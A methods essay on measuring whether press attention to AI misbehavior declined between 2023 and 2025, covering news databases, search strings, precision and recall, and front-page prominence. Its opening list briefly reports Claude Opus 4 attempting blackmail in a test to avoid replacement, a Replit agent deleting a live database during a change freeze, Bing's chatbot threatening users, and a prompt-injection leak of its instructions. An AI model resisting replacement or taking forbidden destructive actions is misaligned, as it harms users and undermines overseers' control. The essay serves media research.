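# Measuring news coverage of AI misbehavior over time

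## What it would mean for attention to decline

Since early 2023, newspapers and broadcasters have carried stories about AI systems that did something their makers or users did not want. In one, a chatbot threatened the people testing it, and in another, a coding tool deleted a company's data. Some people who worry about AI think the press and the public reacted less to each new story between 2023 and 2025. Researchers can test that claim by counting articles, checking how prominently editors placed them, and tracking web searches, social-media posts and public databases of AI incidents. Each of these measures of attention has faults, and a fall in any of them can have several causes.

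Readers may remember some of the cases:

- February 2023: Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, codenamed Sydney, lashed out at its testers. Microsoft quickly capped the length of conversations, as GBH reported in *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023).
- February 2024: Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers, and Google suspended its pictures of people.
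- May 2024: Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, recommended glue as a pizza ingredient.
- May 2025: Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail in a safety test, to stop a fictional company from replacing it.
- July 2025: Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- July 2025: a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes.

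Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for a halt to frontier AI development, predict on the book's website that when AIs try a little harder to escape, "it won't be news". The page with this prediction, *Will there be warning shots?*, describes humanity's response so far as a "collective shrug". A companion page, *The Lemoine Effect*, refers to Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that its LaMDA system was sentient. It argues that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI too early, everyone else rightly dismisses it, and people keep dismissing it after the technology has caught up. The essay *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* similarly predicts that the next time AI may have caused deaths, audiences "will worry less, because they've heard that before".

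These passages do not distinguish between how much people notice an episode, how much it alarms them, and whether they act on it. A story can stay on front pages for a week without leading to any change in the law. Article counts can help measure only how much people notice an episode, and they cannot settle what it meant. The essayist Gwern, writing about Sydney, remarks that a "warning shot" is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", since one person may see a warning where another sees an easily patched bug. Counting can test only the narrower claim that an episode in 2025 drew less attention than a comparable episode in 2023 because of the earlier episodes.

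### Episodes, reports and windows

An *episode* is one publicly reported occasion, or short run of occasions, on which an AI system behaved in a way its makers or users did not want. The definition has to allow for a run because a system can misbehave several times in quick succession, as Bing's chatbot did in February 2023. The timeline in Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* (2024) starts with Microsoft's announcement on 7 February and includes, within days, an article about a trick that made the chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. The chatbot also threatened users that month.

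Incident trackers divide those weeks differently. An *incident* is a tracker's entry for one event, grouping the reports about it, and trackers use the word for much besides misbehavior. The AI Incident Database, a public archive built from submitted news reports, has separate entries for Bing's factual errors, the threats (*Incident 503*), and a mix-up over dates when a user asked about movie showtimes (*Incident 511*). The OECD, an intergovernmental policy organization, runs a separate monitor with an entry for the leaked instructions, *Bing Chatbot Exposes Confidential Instructions After Prompt Injection Attack* (2023). If four such entries held 50 different reports each, the average would be 50 reports per incident, but merging them into one episode would raise it to 200. Anyone comparing coverage over time therefore needs a merging rule that is chosen beforehand and applied the same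 way to 2023 and 2025.

A *report* is one news article or similar item about an episode. Older episodes have had more time to accumulate reports, so a fair comparison counts only those published within a *coverage window*, a fixed number of days after the first report. In *Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events*, Lugos and Gruppi (2026) collected 126,602 online articles published from seven days before to thirty days after each of twelve American disasters and attacks. Coverage peaked on day five, at 8 or 9 percent of the period's articles against a baseline of 3 percent, and returned to the baseline after ten days. Other research found that the average news wave lasts about three weeks. A thirty-day window should therefore include nearly all the reports in an ordinary wave, while a ten-day window may miss the last reports.

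AI episodes often lack the obvious starting date that shootings and tornadoes have. Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, reported that Sydney had rattled users months before the ChatGPT-powered Bing made it notorious. Claude's blackmail happened inside a laboratory, and the public learned of it only when Anthropic published its results. Counting time from first publication avoids guessing when the behavior began. It also measures the reaction to news, which is what the claim is about.

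*Attention* is the amount of coverage, prominence, searching or discussion that an episode receives. Editors control the first two, while the public decides what to search for and discuss. Press and public attention can change separately, since a newspaper may keep covering a subject after its readers have lost interest, or drop one that people still discuss online. A drop in the number of articles is therefore evidence that press attention has declined, but claims about public attention need data on searches or discussion.

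Press attention alone can be measured in more than one way. In a chapter of Vasterman's collection *From Media Hype to Twitter Storm* (2018), Stefan Geiß analyzed 55,207 articles that five German newspapers published in 2006, sorted into 82 issues. He recorded the peak, total and duration of each surge in coverage. A typical surge lasted ten days, peaked at five reports a day above the routine level and added about thirty reports in all. In his data the three measures mostly rose and fell together from issue to issue, which might suggest that any one of them is enough to measure attention.

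Attention can become briefer over time without reaching lower peaks. Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, found that the most popular Twitter hashtags reached about the same average peak every year from 2013 to 2016, but their average time in the top 50 fell from 17.5 hours to 11.9. If AI episodes followed that pattern, comparing their durations would show a clear decline that comparing their peaks would miss. Total coverage would also fall. For example, if daily reports rise steadily to a peak of 40 and then fall steadily to zero, the total is about 400 reports over twenty days but only 200 over ten.

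### Total coverage and the average episode

Much confusion about waning attention comes from a failure to say whether the subject is all coverage of AI misbehavior or the coverage of each episode. A simple identity connects them:

total coverage = number of episodes × average reports per episode

It holds by the definition of an average, as long as each report belongs to only one episode. For example, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports on 13 October 2025, or about 4.4 reports per incident. That average is a poor guide to attention, though, because it depends on how many articles people collect. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes a volunteer who would stop looking for more articles when they added nothing new or when time ran out.

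The total and the average can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example:

| | Episodes | Average reports per episode | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 4 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Year 2 | 10 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Year 3 | 20 | 90 | 1,800 |

Between the first year and the third, the number of episodes grows fivefold and average coverage per episode falls by 70 percent, so total coverage still rises by half. A newspaper reader would see more stories about misbehaving AI every year and would have little reason to suspect that the typical episode was getting less space. Hans Mathias Kepplinger, in his preface to the Vasterman volume, observes that media users find it very hard to tell an increase in reports from an increase in the incidents behind them. For the same reason, personal impressions are weak evidence of whether attention to each episode is declining.

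The average number of reports per episode can fall even when comparable episodes get as much coverage as before. Suppose Year 3 contained four episodes with 300 reports each, exactly like those of Year 1, and sixteen small ones that shared the other 600 reports. The table's last row would look the same, but the whole fall in the average would come from minor episodes that had no counterpart in Year 1. The claim concerns comparable episodes, so a falling average supports it only once other explanations for the fall are ruled out.

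### Rival explanations

The claim requires habituation as the explanation, meaning that people react less because they have seen similar cases before. Habituation predicts that the fifth chatbot to threaten a user will get less coverage than the second, even if the threat is equally serious and there is no more competing news that week. It also implies that a new kind of misbehavior should revive interest, at least partly. The Lemoine effect is a stronger claim, that people ignore later cases that are worse than the first.

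Research on other subjects gives some reason to expect the reverse, at least for a while. Hellmeier, Weidmann and Rød (2018), in *In the Spotlight*, studied protests in authoritarian countries from 2003 to 2012, using a database that recorded events separately from the reports about them. Protests that came soon after a heavily covered one received more coverage than their turnout, violence and country would predict. The researchers suggest that the public wants to know what happens next and that journalists already on the scene can report it cheaply. The effect faded quickly and did not cross national borders, so it does not rule out habituation over two or three years, but it does mean that the spacing of episodes matters. The Grok and Replit episodes fell in the same month, and the first may have drawn more attention to the second.

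A crowded news agenda could produce a falling average even if nobody grew tired of the subject. Geiß gives the example of a campaign against garbage that gets less coverage because it starts during the Olympic Games. Similarly, an AI episode would get less coverage when other AI episodes or big unrelated stories compete for space, and coverage would recover when they are absent. Habituation would keep coverage low even in a slow week. Geiß also found that issues with frequent surges in coverage, such as violent crime, tended to have shorter surges, but that pattern fits both explanations equally well. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues measured a speed-up that is a broader form of crowding, and they attribute it to people producing and consuming ever more content. If the speed-up continued after their data ended in 2018, attention to stories unrelated to AI should have become shorter-lived too.

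Attention may have declined because the later episodes were milder. Yudkowsky and Soares concede something similar on If Anyone Builds It, writing that the warning signs "all happened in the least worrying way possible", often in contrived laboratory tests. That would explain a weak reaction throughout, but it would explain a decline only if *severity*, meaning the amount of harm done, had fallen over time. The short list above shows no obvious fall. Bing's threats came to nothing, whereas Replit's agent later destroyed real records. If mildness is nonetheless the cause, the decline should disappear when researchers compare episodes of equal severity.

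Wider use of AI is likely to produce many more small episodes. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count of incidents combines exposure (the amount of use), the harm per unit of exposure, and reporting propensity (the chance that an event gets reported). The paper estimates that American users' conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 4 million to 12 million. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, grew from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the harmful share fell by almost half even though the number rose. These are rough estimates that extend OpenAI's figures to the whole industry, but they show how episodes can multiply while the systems become safer to use.

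Growth in AI news overall can bias a measure of attention upward or downward. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) cites five studies that found a sharp increase in coverage of AI, but four date from 2020 or earlier and so don't cover the period after ChatGPT's release. A newsroom with more AI reporters will probably write more about any given episode, which would hide habituation in a raw count of articles. The episode's share of all AI articles may shrink even if the count holds steady. Growth should therefore make the count and the share disagree, whereas strong habituation should lower both.

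The last alternative explanation is a change in the measurement tools. Databases add and lose outlets, search companies revise their methods, and volunteers come and go. A decline caused by such a change should begin on a particular date, appear in only one tool, and affect unrelated topics in that tool too. Slow data entry instead affects the most recent incidents, which may appear neglected until the records are complete. Incidents can enter the AI Incident Database days or months after they occur, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*.

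Several of these causes may well operate at once. Habituation is the hardest to identify because researchers infer it largely from the decline that the other causes don't explain, so they will mistake the effect of any factor they overlook for habituation.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs's classic account of why interest in a public problem fades, argues that American domestic problems tend to pass through an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages. In the first stage, the problem exists, often in its worst form, but only experts and interest groups are alarmed. In the second, dramatic events bring it to public notice, and people are confident that society can solve it quickly. In the third, people gradually learn what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. In the fourth,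 interest declines as some people grow discouraged, others feel threatened and suppress thoughts of the problem, and others get bored. In the fifth, the problem remains in "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

Downs's cycle describes interest in a problem over months or years, but the claim about AI concerns the response to each event in a series, so the claim doesn't follow from the cycle. Interest can fall between events and still rise just as high when the next one comes. Downs allows for such rises in his final stage, and he held that problems that have been through the cycle receive more attention on average than those the public has yet to discover. In his account, people lose interest chiefly because they learn how difficult and expensive the remedy would be, not because events repeat.

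Downs also limited the cycle to problems that meet three conditions: most people do not suffer much from them, a majority or powerful groups benefit from their causes, and they lack exciting qualities or have lost them. Chatbot misbehavior arguably meets the first two conditions, but it fits the third poorly because a machine that threatens its users makes a lively story. Downs's example is the urban riots of the 1960s, which held the public's interest while television showed them every night and lost it when the riots, or the broadcasts, stopped. In a passage reprinted by the Washington Monthly, the political scientist Danny Hayes applies the cycle to shootings and natural disasters, and he also says that journalists move on unless new events keep drawing them back.

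Hellmeier and colleagues cite a study of the *New York Times* in which a protest's chances of front-page attention depended on where its issue stood in the cycle. An AI episode might similarly get less prominent coverage if it arrived while general interest was fading, and more if it arrived during a revival. The cycle therefore gives no reason to expect each episode to draw less attention than the last.

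## Counting articles in news databases

Counting articles is the most direct way to compare the press attention two episodes received. A researcher has to choose outlets, write a search string, set the dates, retrieve the results, remove duplicates and discard articles about other subjects. A careless choice at any of these steps can make a later episode look neglected.

The choice of outlets comes first because a minority of websites produce most online news. *Two Tales of the World* (Kwak and An, 2016) compared GDELT and Event Registry, two large databases of online news, and found that the busiest tenth of the websites supplied almost 80 percent of the articles in each. Among the top hundred sites, it found little or no relation between how much a site published and how many people visited it. A count across every available source therefore mostly measures what prolific sites publish,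 regardless of how many people read them.

The database checks each article against the search string, a set of words and phrases joined by AND, OR and NOT. The search dates should begin before the thirty-day coverage window and end after it, so that the search catches the first report. Kwak and An found that GDELT's daily totals dropped at weekends, so a window of three or four days could undercount coverage of an episode that began on a Friday, but the effect is small over thirty days.

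Many of the results will be copies, since newspapers print news agencies' stories and portals republish other outlets' work. *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (El Ouadi and Beskow, 2026) found that MSN and Yahoo News alone supplied more than a million of the 96 million articles that GDELT indexed in the first half of 2023. Software can find copies by comparing headlines and then wording, treating two articles as the same if, say, 80 percent of the text matches. Whether to delete them depends on what the count is for. An editor who chooses to run an agency story about a chatbot is paying attention to the chatbot, unlike a site that automatically posts everything the agency sends. A reasonable compromise is to leave out portals and automated sites, count a text once for each remaining outlet that ran it, and record the number of distinct texts separately.

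The last step is to read the articles, or a random sample of them, and see how many are about the episode.

### Search strings for Bing and Grok

A string for the threats and insults from Bing's chatbot might look like this, with a search from 7 February to 31 March 2023:

```
(Bing OR Sydney) AND Microsoft AND (chatbot OR "chat bot" OR AI)
AND (threat* OR insult* OR hostile OR unhinged OR "in love")
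```

The asterisk stands for any ending, so "threat*" also finds "threatened". The string includes "in love" because the chatbot declared its love for a *New York Times* columnist. Requiring "Microsoft" excludes most articles about the city of Sydney, though the string would still retrieve one in which Microsoft warned Sydney businesses about AI and cyber threats. The string would miss an article that called the chatbot "creepy" and used none of the listed words. It would also miss most articles about the leak of the chatbot's hidden instructions, so a researcher who treats the leak as part of the same episode needs to add terms such as "prompt injection".

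Grok's antisemitic posts are easier to search for. The dates here could run from 1 July to 31 August 2025:

```
Grok AND (xAI OR Musk OR chatbot)
AND (antisemit* OR "anti-semitic" OR "anti-semitism" OR Hitler OR MechaHitler OR Nazi*)
```

"Grok" is a rare word, and hardly anyone had a reason to write "MechaHitler" before that July. The main difficulty is passing mentions, such as a single sentence about the posts in a business article about xAI. It would be odd to give that sentence the same weight as a full report. One could count an article only if the episode appears in its headline or first three paragraphs. The same rule has to apply to Bing, because Microsoft's later announcements also mentioned Sydney in passing.

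Databases process the same search string differently, and they can change how they do so without warning. Researchers updating a dataset of military disputes discovered that Nexis Uni, a subscription archive, no longer matched "AFP" to Agence France-Presse. When they retrieved the missing stories for 2012, they found 25 more incidents and three more disputes. Factiva, another subscription archive, searches only the headline and lead paragraph unless the user selects the full article, according to Queen's University Library's *Factiva* guide. The default setting would exclude many passing mentions, but the resulting count could not be compared with a full-text count from another database.

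### Estimating precision and recall

*Validation of Database Search Terms for Content Analysis* (2006), which used cancer news as its example, proposed judging a search phrase by two criteria. *Precision* is the share of retrieved articles that are relevant, and *recall* is the share of relevant articles that the search retrieves. Together they turn a raw count into an estimate of the true number:

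relevant articles = articles retrieved × precision ÷ recall

Precision is easy to estimate by reading a random sample of the results. Recall is harder because it depends on articles that the search did not find. One solution is to run a second, much broader search and read a sample of what only the broad search retrieved. For Bing the broad string could be "Microsoft AND (Bing OR Sydney OR chatbot)", and for Grok simply "Grok OR xAI". The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic:

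| | Bing | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Articles retrieved by the narrow string | 900 | 1,000 |
| Relevant articles in a sample of 200 | 160 | 180 |
| Precision | 80% | 90% |
| Estimated relevant articles retrieved | 720 | 900 |
| Further articles found only by the broad string | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Relevant articles in a sample of 400 | 28 | 10 |
| Estimated relevant articles missed | 280 | 50 |
| Recall | 72% | 95% |
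| Estimated total of relevant articles | 1,000 | 950 |

Grok got 11 percent more coverage than Bing by the raw counts, but 5 percent less by the corrected totals. The results differ because the Grok search string finds a larger share of the relevant articles. Searches for recent episodes may often have this advantage, since the press now has settled names for products that were new in 2023.

With samples of this size, the 95 percent margin of error is about 100 articles either way for Bing and 50 for Grok, so the example cannot show which episode received more coverage. Most of the error for Bing comes from the 28 missed articles, each of which stands for ten others. Reading more of the articles that only the broad search found would therefore reduce the error more than reading more of the narrow results.

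The estimate also leaves out articles that the database never collected, because it measures only how well the search string works within the database.

### How the databases collect news

GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, scans news websites around the world and publishes new files every fifteen minutes. For each article it records the web address, the people and places mentioned, the themes and the tone. It does not supply the text, so researchers have to download each article from the publisher to check whether it is relevant. Kwak and An found that 99.9 percent of GDELT's documents in 2015 came from the web and the rest from BBC Monitoring, although GDELT advertises that it also covers broadcast and print.

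GDELT is free and enormous, but its figures need checking before use. When Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues (2022) tried to extract a list of protests in six European countries from it, they had to collect additional data, translate articles by machine, train software to classify them and have people check the results. They concluded in *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories* that researchers should not take such databases "at face value". Counting episodes of AI misbehavior is unlikely to be any easier, since GDELT has a built-in category for protests but none for misbehavior by AI systems.

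Media Cloud is an open news archive that a nonprofit group and two American universities run for researchers. *Media Cloud 2.0* (Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. For each news site in a directory, the software looks for RSS feeds, which are machine-readable lists of new articles, or for the similar lists that publishers prepare for Google News. It checks these lists regularly, downloads the articles and indexes their full text, usually within about a day. In December 2025 about 26,000 sources were active, and the archive was growing by almost 400,000 stories a day. Users can search the text and download headlines and web addresses, but not the articles themselves, because of copyright. The archive deliberately leaves out niche blogs, marketing sites and syndication services. It also misses articles that never appear in a feed or sit behind a paywall.

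When Kwak and An examined Event Registry, which supplies the OECD's incident monitor, it also relied mainly on RSS feeds and indexed articles in 14 languages, compared with an average of 64 in GDELT. Its programming interface limits how fast users can query the collection, and Kwak and An needed several days to retrieve ten days of news.

Nexis Uni and Factiva license articles from publishers, so paywalls and blocks on automated downloading affect them much less, and their users can read the full text. However, an outlet can disappear from a database when its contract ends. Factiva has more than 28,000 sources in 23 languages, according to Queen's University Library, but these may not include the outlets that matter for AI.

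In *A Comparison of News Databases’ Coverage of Digital-Native News*, Gilbert and Watkins looked for 121 popular or prizewinning American outlets in Nexis Uni, Factiva and two similar databases in April 2019. They found 92 percent of the outlets that began in print in at least one database, but only 14 of the 47 that began online. Nexis Uni had five of those 47 and Factiva had six. None of the four carried The Verge, Gizmodo, Vox or BuzzFeed News. Technology sites often report a chatbot's misbehavior first and return to it repeatedly, so a count from these databases could miss much of the early coverage.

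The archives may have added some of these outlets since 2019, but Gilbert and Watkins warn that databases tend to add recent issues of online publications without their back catalogs. If an archive had added The Verge in 2024 without its older articles, the site's articles would count toward Grok's total but not Bing's, which could hide a real decline.

### How much the databases disagree

Kwak and An compared GDELT and Event Registry on the first day of each month from March to December 2015. GDELT held between 2.3 and 6.4 times as many articles, depending on the day. GDELT indexed 63,268 websites and Event Registry indexed 20,754, but only 13,867 appeared in both. Event Registry lacked 40 percent of the busiest tenth of GDELT's sites, so the sites it missed were not all obscure.

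El Ouadi and Beskow more recently compared GDELT with Common Crawl News, a public archive of pages copied from news sites. Their comparison covers January to June 2023, the months around the Bing episode. Each database held about 100 million articles, but only 4,626 websites appeared in both, about 5 percent of all the sites in either. The true overlap may well be larger, because the study's list of leading Common Crawl sites keeps the prefix "www." on some addresses while its GDELT list has none, so a single site could count as two. Size is also a poor guide to quality, since more than 92,000 of the Common Crawl "articles" were pages from the shoe company Nike.

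Results also differ between commercial archives. According to Syracuse University's *Liebler co-authors paper on news content analysis*, Noah Buntain, Carol Liebler and Kyle Webster compared Factiva, Google News, NewsBank, Nexis Uni and ProQuest and found considerable differences in the number of stories, the types of media and the coverage of one event. They also reviewed content analyses from 2015 to 2020 and found that Nexis Uni was the most commonly used database and that researchers rarely justified their choice of database or mentioned its limitations.

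Databases with very different totals can still produce similar rankings of which subjects receive more coverage. Kwak and An found that GDELT and Event Registry ranked countries similarly by the number of articles that mentioned them, with a correlation of 0.87, although the two databases drew on different websites. However, their test covered only countries within a single year. Ranking AI episodes across three years also requires each database to collect news in the same way throughout.

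### Results that change after the event

Repeating a news database search for a past period often returns a different number of articles. For *On the Replicability of Data Collection Using Online News Databases*, researchers ran identical searches in Factiva and Nexis Uni about once a week from February to October 2019, covering past periods such as January 2011 and the years 2011 to 2018. The number of results usually changed by less than 1 percent from one week to the next, but the changes could add up to more over the whole study. One Nexis Uni search returned about 92,000 stories at its highest and 7,606 fewer (8 percent) at its lowest.

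The largest jump came in Factiva in August or September, when the number of Associated Press stories rose sharply. The article describes the number as almost doubling, but its appendix gives an increase of nearly 50 percent. Factiva had begun to include AP Photostream, a photo news service, at about the same time. The researchers could not determine whether Factiva had licensed new material or reclassified material it already had.

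The addition raised the counts for 2015 and later years but not for earlier ones. Anyone who compared 2014 with 2015 after that summer would have seen a false surge in Associated Press coverage. A similar addition to an archive's holdings from 2024 onward would inflate Grok's count but not Bing's, and the loss of a source's recent articles would create a false decline. Running both searches on the same day keeps ordinary weekly drift from affecting the comparison, but it doesn't protect against a change that affects only some years. A researcher can guard against that by saving the full list of results and checking which outlets and kinds of item contribute to each count.

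Factiva's dates were also slightly unreliable. Searching for a single day sometimes returned a different number of articles from searching the whole month and counting only that day's articles. This hardly affects a thirty-day total, but it could change the height of a one-day peak.

### How a database can produce a false decline

Media Cloud's total story volume has fallen since 2022. Bermejo and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that websites may have tightened controls on automated access in response to generative AI, or that fewer sites now publish RSS feeds. They also report that paywalls and blocks have been a growing obstacle over the project's lifetime. To make up for the loss of RSS feeds, the new version of Media Cloud also reads the lists that publishers prepare for Google News.

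The fall in volume coincides with the period when attention to AI misbehavior supposedly declined. If the press published 1,000 articles about an episode in 2023 and 1,000 about a comparable one in 2025, a database that collected 60 percent of all articles in the first year and 45 percent in the second would contain 600 and then 450. Attention would appear to have dropped by a quarter when only the database's coverage had changed.

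Dividing by the total number of articles in the database (explained in a later section) would solve the problem only if the database lost the same proportion of articles from every outlet. It may lose more from large publishers, which have the most to gain from paywalls and from blocking AI companies, and which may also publish a disproportionate share of AI news. Suppose an episode in 2023 and another in 2025 each received 1,000 articles, 600 of them from large publishers, which publish only a fifth of all news. In 2023 the database collects 60 percent of all articles. In 2025 it still collects 60 percent of other outlets' articles but only 30 percent of large publishers'. It would then count 600 articles about the first episode and 420 about the second, a drop of 30 percent, while its total volume would fall by only 10 percent. The second episode's share of all news would appear about 22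 percent smaller than the first's.

Media Cloud also changed its technology during the period. Its present system began collecting news in early 2023, at about the time of the Bing episode, and the old one shut down that December. The team then reprocessed the older archive so that all years would follow the same methods, finishing in September 2025. Reprocessing cannot recover articles that the old system never downloaded. Researchers should discard any counts for the earlier years that were made before the reprocessing was finished.

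GDELT had an outage in the middle of 2025. *ReGKG-2025* (2026), which describes an effort to rebuild the missing data, reports that 1,665 consecutive fifteen-minute files are absent from one of GDELT's main databases. The gap runs from the evening of 14 June to the early hours of 2 July. GDELT has not documented the cause, according to *Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records* (2026).

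The Grok and Replit episodes came after the gap, so it does not affect their coverage windows. But Anthropic disclosed Claude's blackmail on 22 May, so a thirty-day window would lose more than six days at the end. The count would include the first reports but not later commentary, and the episode would seem to have faded faster than it did. The gap also affects any measure of how far Grok coverage rose above its usual level in the preceding weeks.

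The rebuilt dataset partly fills the gap with a sample of archived articles for every missing file, and it includes weights that help researchers adjust for uneven coverage of sources and days. Searching another database for the same dates would be simpler and would also help check the sample. *Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records* compared GDELT's records with records rebuilt from archived articles and found that they matched about as well from July to December 2025 as they had before the outage. That suggests GDELT still processed articles in the same way, but it doesn't show that GDELT still collected from the same outlets.

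### Keywords and outlets in two studies of AI news

Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos used GDELT for two studies of how the press covers AI risks. Both show how strongly keywords and outlet filters affect which articles are collected, though neither measured attention to particular episodes.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* retrieved *New York Times* articles that contained "A.I." or "Artificial Intelligence" and selected 31 relevant phrases that appeared often. It did the same with 2,724 articles from the AI Incident Database and found nine more. Deriving keywords from real articles is better than guessing them, and the second source added terms from stories about failures. The final list still includes some phrases only loosely connected to AI, such as "virtual reality" and "weapons system", which lower its precision.

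The list names few products. It includes "ChatGPT" and "Stable Diffusion" but not Bing, Gemini, Claude or Grok. Most articles about Grok would still qualify because they call it a chatbot. But journalists may stop explaining what a product is as readers become familiar with it, and the same list would then miss more articles each year. The researchers used incident reports only up to June 2023, so the list could not include names that became common later. A list for comparing 2023 with 2025 should draw on articles from both years.

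The second study, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, applied essentially the same keywords to more countries. Both covered January 2022 to October 2024, and both lost most of their articles before the analysis began:

| Articles remaining | *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* | Allaham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved from GDELT | 921,057 | 1,218,058 |
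| From outlets on a Media Cloud list | 178,172 | 235,636 |
| From outlets with a suitable rating of political leaning | not applied | 163,314 |
| Text successfully downloaded | 31,252 | 42,853 |

Both studies used Media Cloud's list of 1,064 English-language news outlets to exclude press-release services, aggregators and corporate blogs. This filter removed about four-fifths of the articles in each study. An unfiltered GDELT count for an AI episode may therefore consist largely of pages from sites most people would not regard as news outlets. If the number of such sites grew between 2023 and 2025, the count would also grow.

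The final losses came from paywalls, sign-up pages and dead links, which could distort a comparison over time in either direction. Tighter paywalls remove recent articles, while dead links mostly remove old ones. Gilbert and Watkins cite research in which half the online references in communication journals had stopped working after two years. Someone who downloads articles about Bing and Grok today might therefore lose more of the Bing coverage to dead links and more of the Grok coverage to paywalls. It is safer to count the addresses the database recorded at the time and use the downloaded text only to check relevance.

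Both studies used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described an effect of AI on people or society. To test it, Allaham and colleagues compared its answers with human judgments of 300 articles and obtained a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.83, averaged over the "yes" and "no" answers. These figures don't measure how many relevant articles the keywords missed, because the sample included only articles that the keywords had found. A language model could still do much of the reading that the Bing and Grok searches require, provided that the researcher tests it separately on each episode, because a model that is stricter about one than the other would introduce a new bias.

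### Using a fixed panel

A *fixed panel* is a set of outlets that the researcher chooses in advance and keeps the same for the whole period. It removes the effect of websites entering and leaving a database. A panel for AI episodes might contain forty outlets, including national newspapers, broadcasters' websites, tabloids and technology sites. Each would have to publish throughout 2023, 2024 and 2025. This would exclude BuzzFeed News, which closed in 2023 and so could report on Bing but not on Grok.

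The researcher should choose the panel without looking at how much each outlet wrote about the episodes. Picking the outlets that covered Sydney most heavily would almost guarantee a decline in measured coverage, since some of them would have been unusually interested that month and then returned to normal. Selecting outlets by circulation, web traffic or an existing list such as Media Cloud's is more neutral. Giving every outlet equal weight, or reporting how many of the forty covered the episode at all, keeps two or three prolific sites from dominating the result.

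Even when the list of outlets stays the same, a database may collect fewer articles from some of them, which is probably part of what has happened at Media Cloud. The researcher should therefore check each outlet's total number of articles every month. If a newspaper's total falls from 3,000 to 400 while its website appears to publish as many articles as before, the database has stopped collecting most of them. The researcher then has to remove the newspaper from the panel for every year or get the missing articles from another source.

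The next step is to repeat the count in a second database that obtains its articles differently. GDELT and Media Cloud both gather news from the open web, so a publisher that blocks automated access may disappear from both. Pairing one of them with Factiva or Nexis Uni gives a better test, although the panel may have to be limited to outlets that both databases carry.

Matching individual articles between databases reveals more than comparing totals. Suppose Factiva finds 60 relevant articles about Bing from the panel, and Media Cloud has 48 of them. Media Cloud is collecting roughly 80 percent of the panel's coverage. If it has only 36 of Factiva's 60 articles about Grok, its rate has fallen to 60 percent, and its count would drop by a quarter even if the press had written just as much. This calculation assumes that the articles in Factiva are typical of the panel's coverage, and it will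 overstate Media Cloud's rate if both databases tend to miss the same articles. That bias matters less when comparing the two episodes, as long as it is similar in both years.

A decline that appears in both databases, with steady collection from each outlet, would be good evidence that the panel published less on the subject. Checking whether editors also moved the stories off their homepages requires separate records. A fixed panel also excludes newsletters and websites that started after 2023, so it can't show whether coverage moved to them. A second panel of outlets that were prominent in 2025 can help detect that shift. If the newer outlets covered Grok heavily while the older ones covered it less, part of the apparent decline would be a change in who reports on AI.

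## Front pages, homepages and broadcast time

An article count gives the lead story on a front page the same weight as a short item deep in the technology section. Measures of *prominence*, or how visibly an outlet placed a story, distinguish the two. A news website can publish as many articles as its staff can write, but a newspaper's front page has limited space and an evening newscast has limited time. A story placed there keeps another out, so placement shows which stories editors preferred. The GDELT Project gives the example of an outlet that steadily publishes articles about Syria but features none of them on its homepage.

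Coverage of AI misbehavior could similarly become less prominent even if the number of articles stayed the same. A newspaper with more technology reporters might run as many articles about a hostile chatbot in 2025 as in 2023, but put them in the business section instead of on the front page.

### Print front pages

*Modeling "Newsworthiness" for Lead-Generation Across Corpora* (2021) defines newsworthiness as the likelihood that a piece of information will appear on the front page of a major newspaper. The definition is crude because it treats all inside pages alike, but anyone with page numbers can apply it.

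The *New York Times* makes its articles' print page numbers available to software. Its search service covers articles from 18 September 1851 to the present, according to API Evangelist's *The New York Times Article Search API*, and a companion service returns a whole month of articles at once. liblab, a company that makes tools for programmers, lists the fields in each record, which include the print page and section, the newsroom desk and the word count. All of them are optional, so a missing page number could mean the article ran only online or the record is incomplete.

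The archive spans 2023 to 2025, but a researcher should still check what share of each month's articles have page numbers, because a drop in that share would look like a drop in prominence. The section matters too, because a search for "page 1" would mix the newspaper's front page, which is page 1 of section A, with the first pages of other sections, such as section B.

For other newspapers, researchers can take page numbers from subscription archives such as Nexis Uni or look at scanned front pages. Scans also show the headline size, the photographs and the short pointers to stories inside. But someone has to read the scans and count the missing days, because some collections are less complete than others. This work is manageable for a few newspapers. *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026) describes hand-coding every front-page article in the *New York Times* and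 the *Washington Post* for about ten weeks before the American midterm elections of November 2022.

Print front pages reach fewer readers each year, and editors have shifted their effort to homepages. Welsh, Kaz and colleagues (2025) recount in *NewsHomepages* how the daily meeting where *New York Times* editors chose the front page became a meeting about the homepage. A story that missed the printed front page in 2025 may therefore have had a more prominent place online, so measuring coverage also requires checking homepages.

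### Archived homepages

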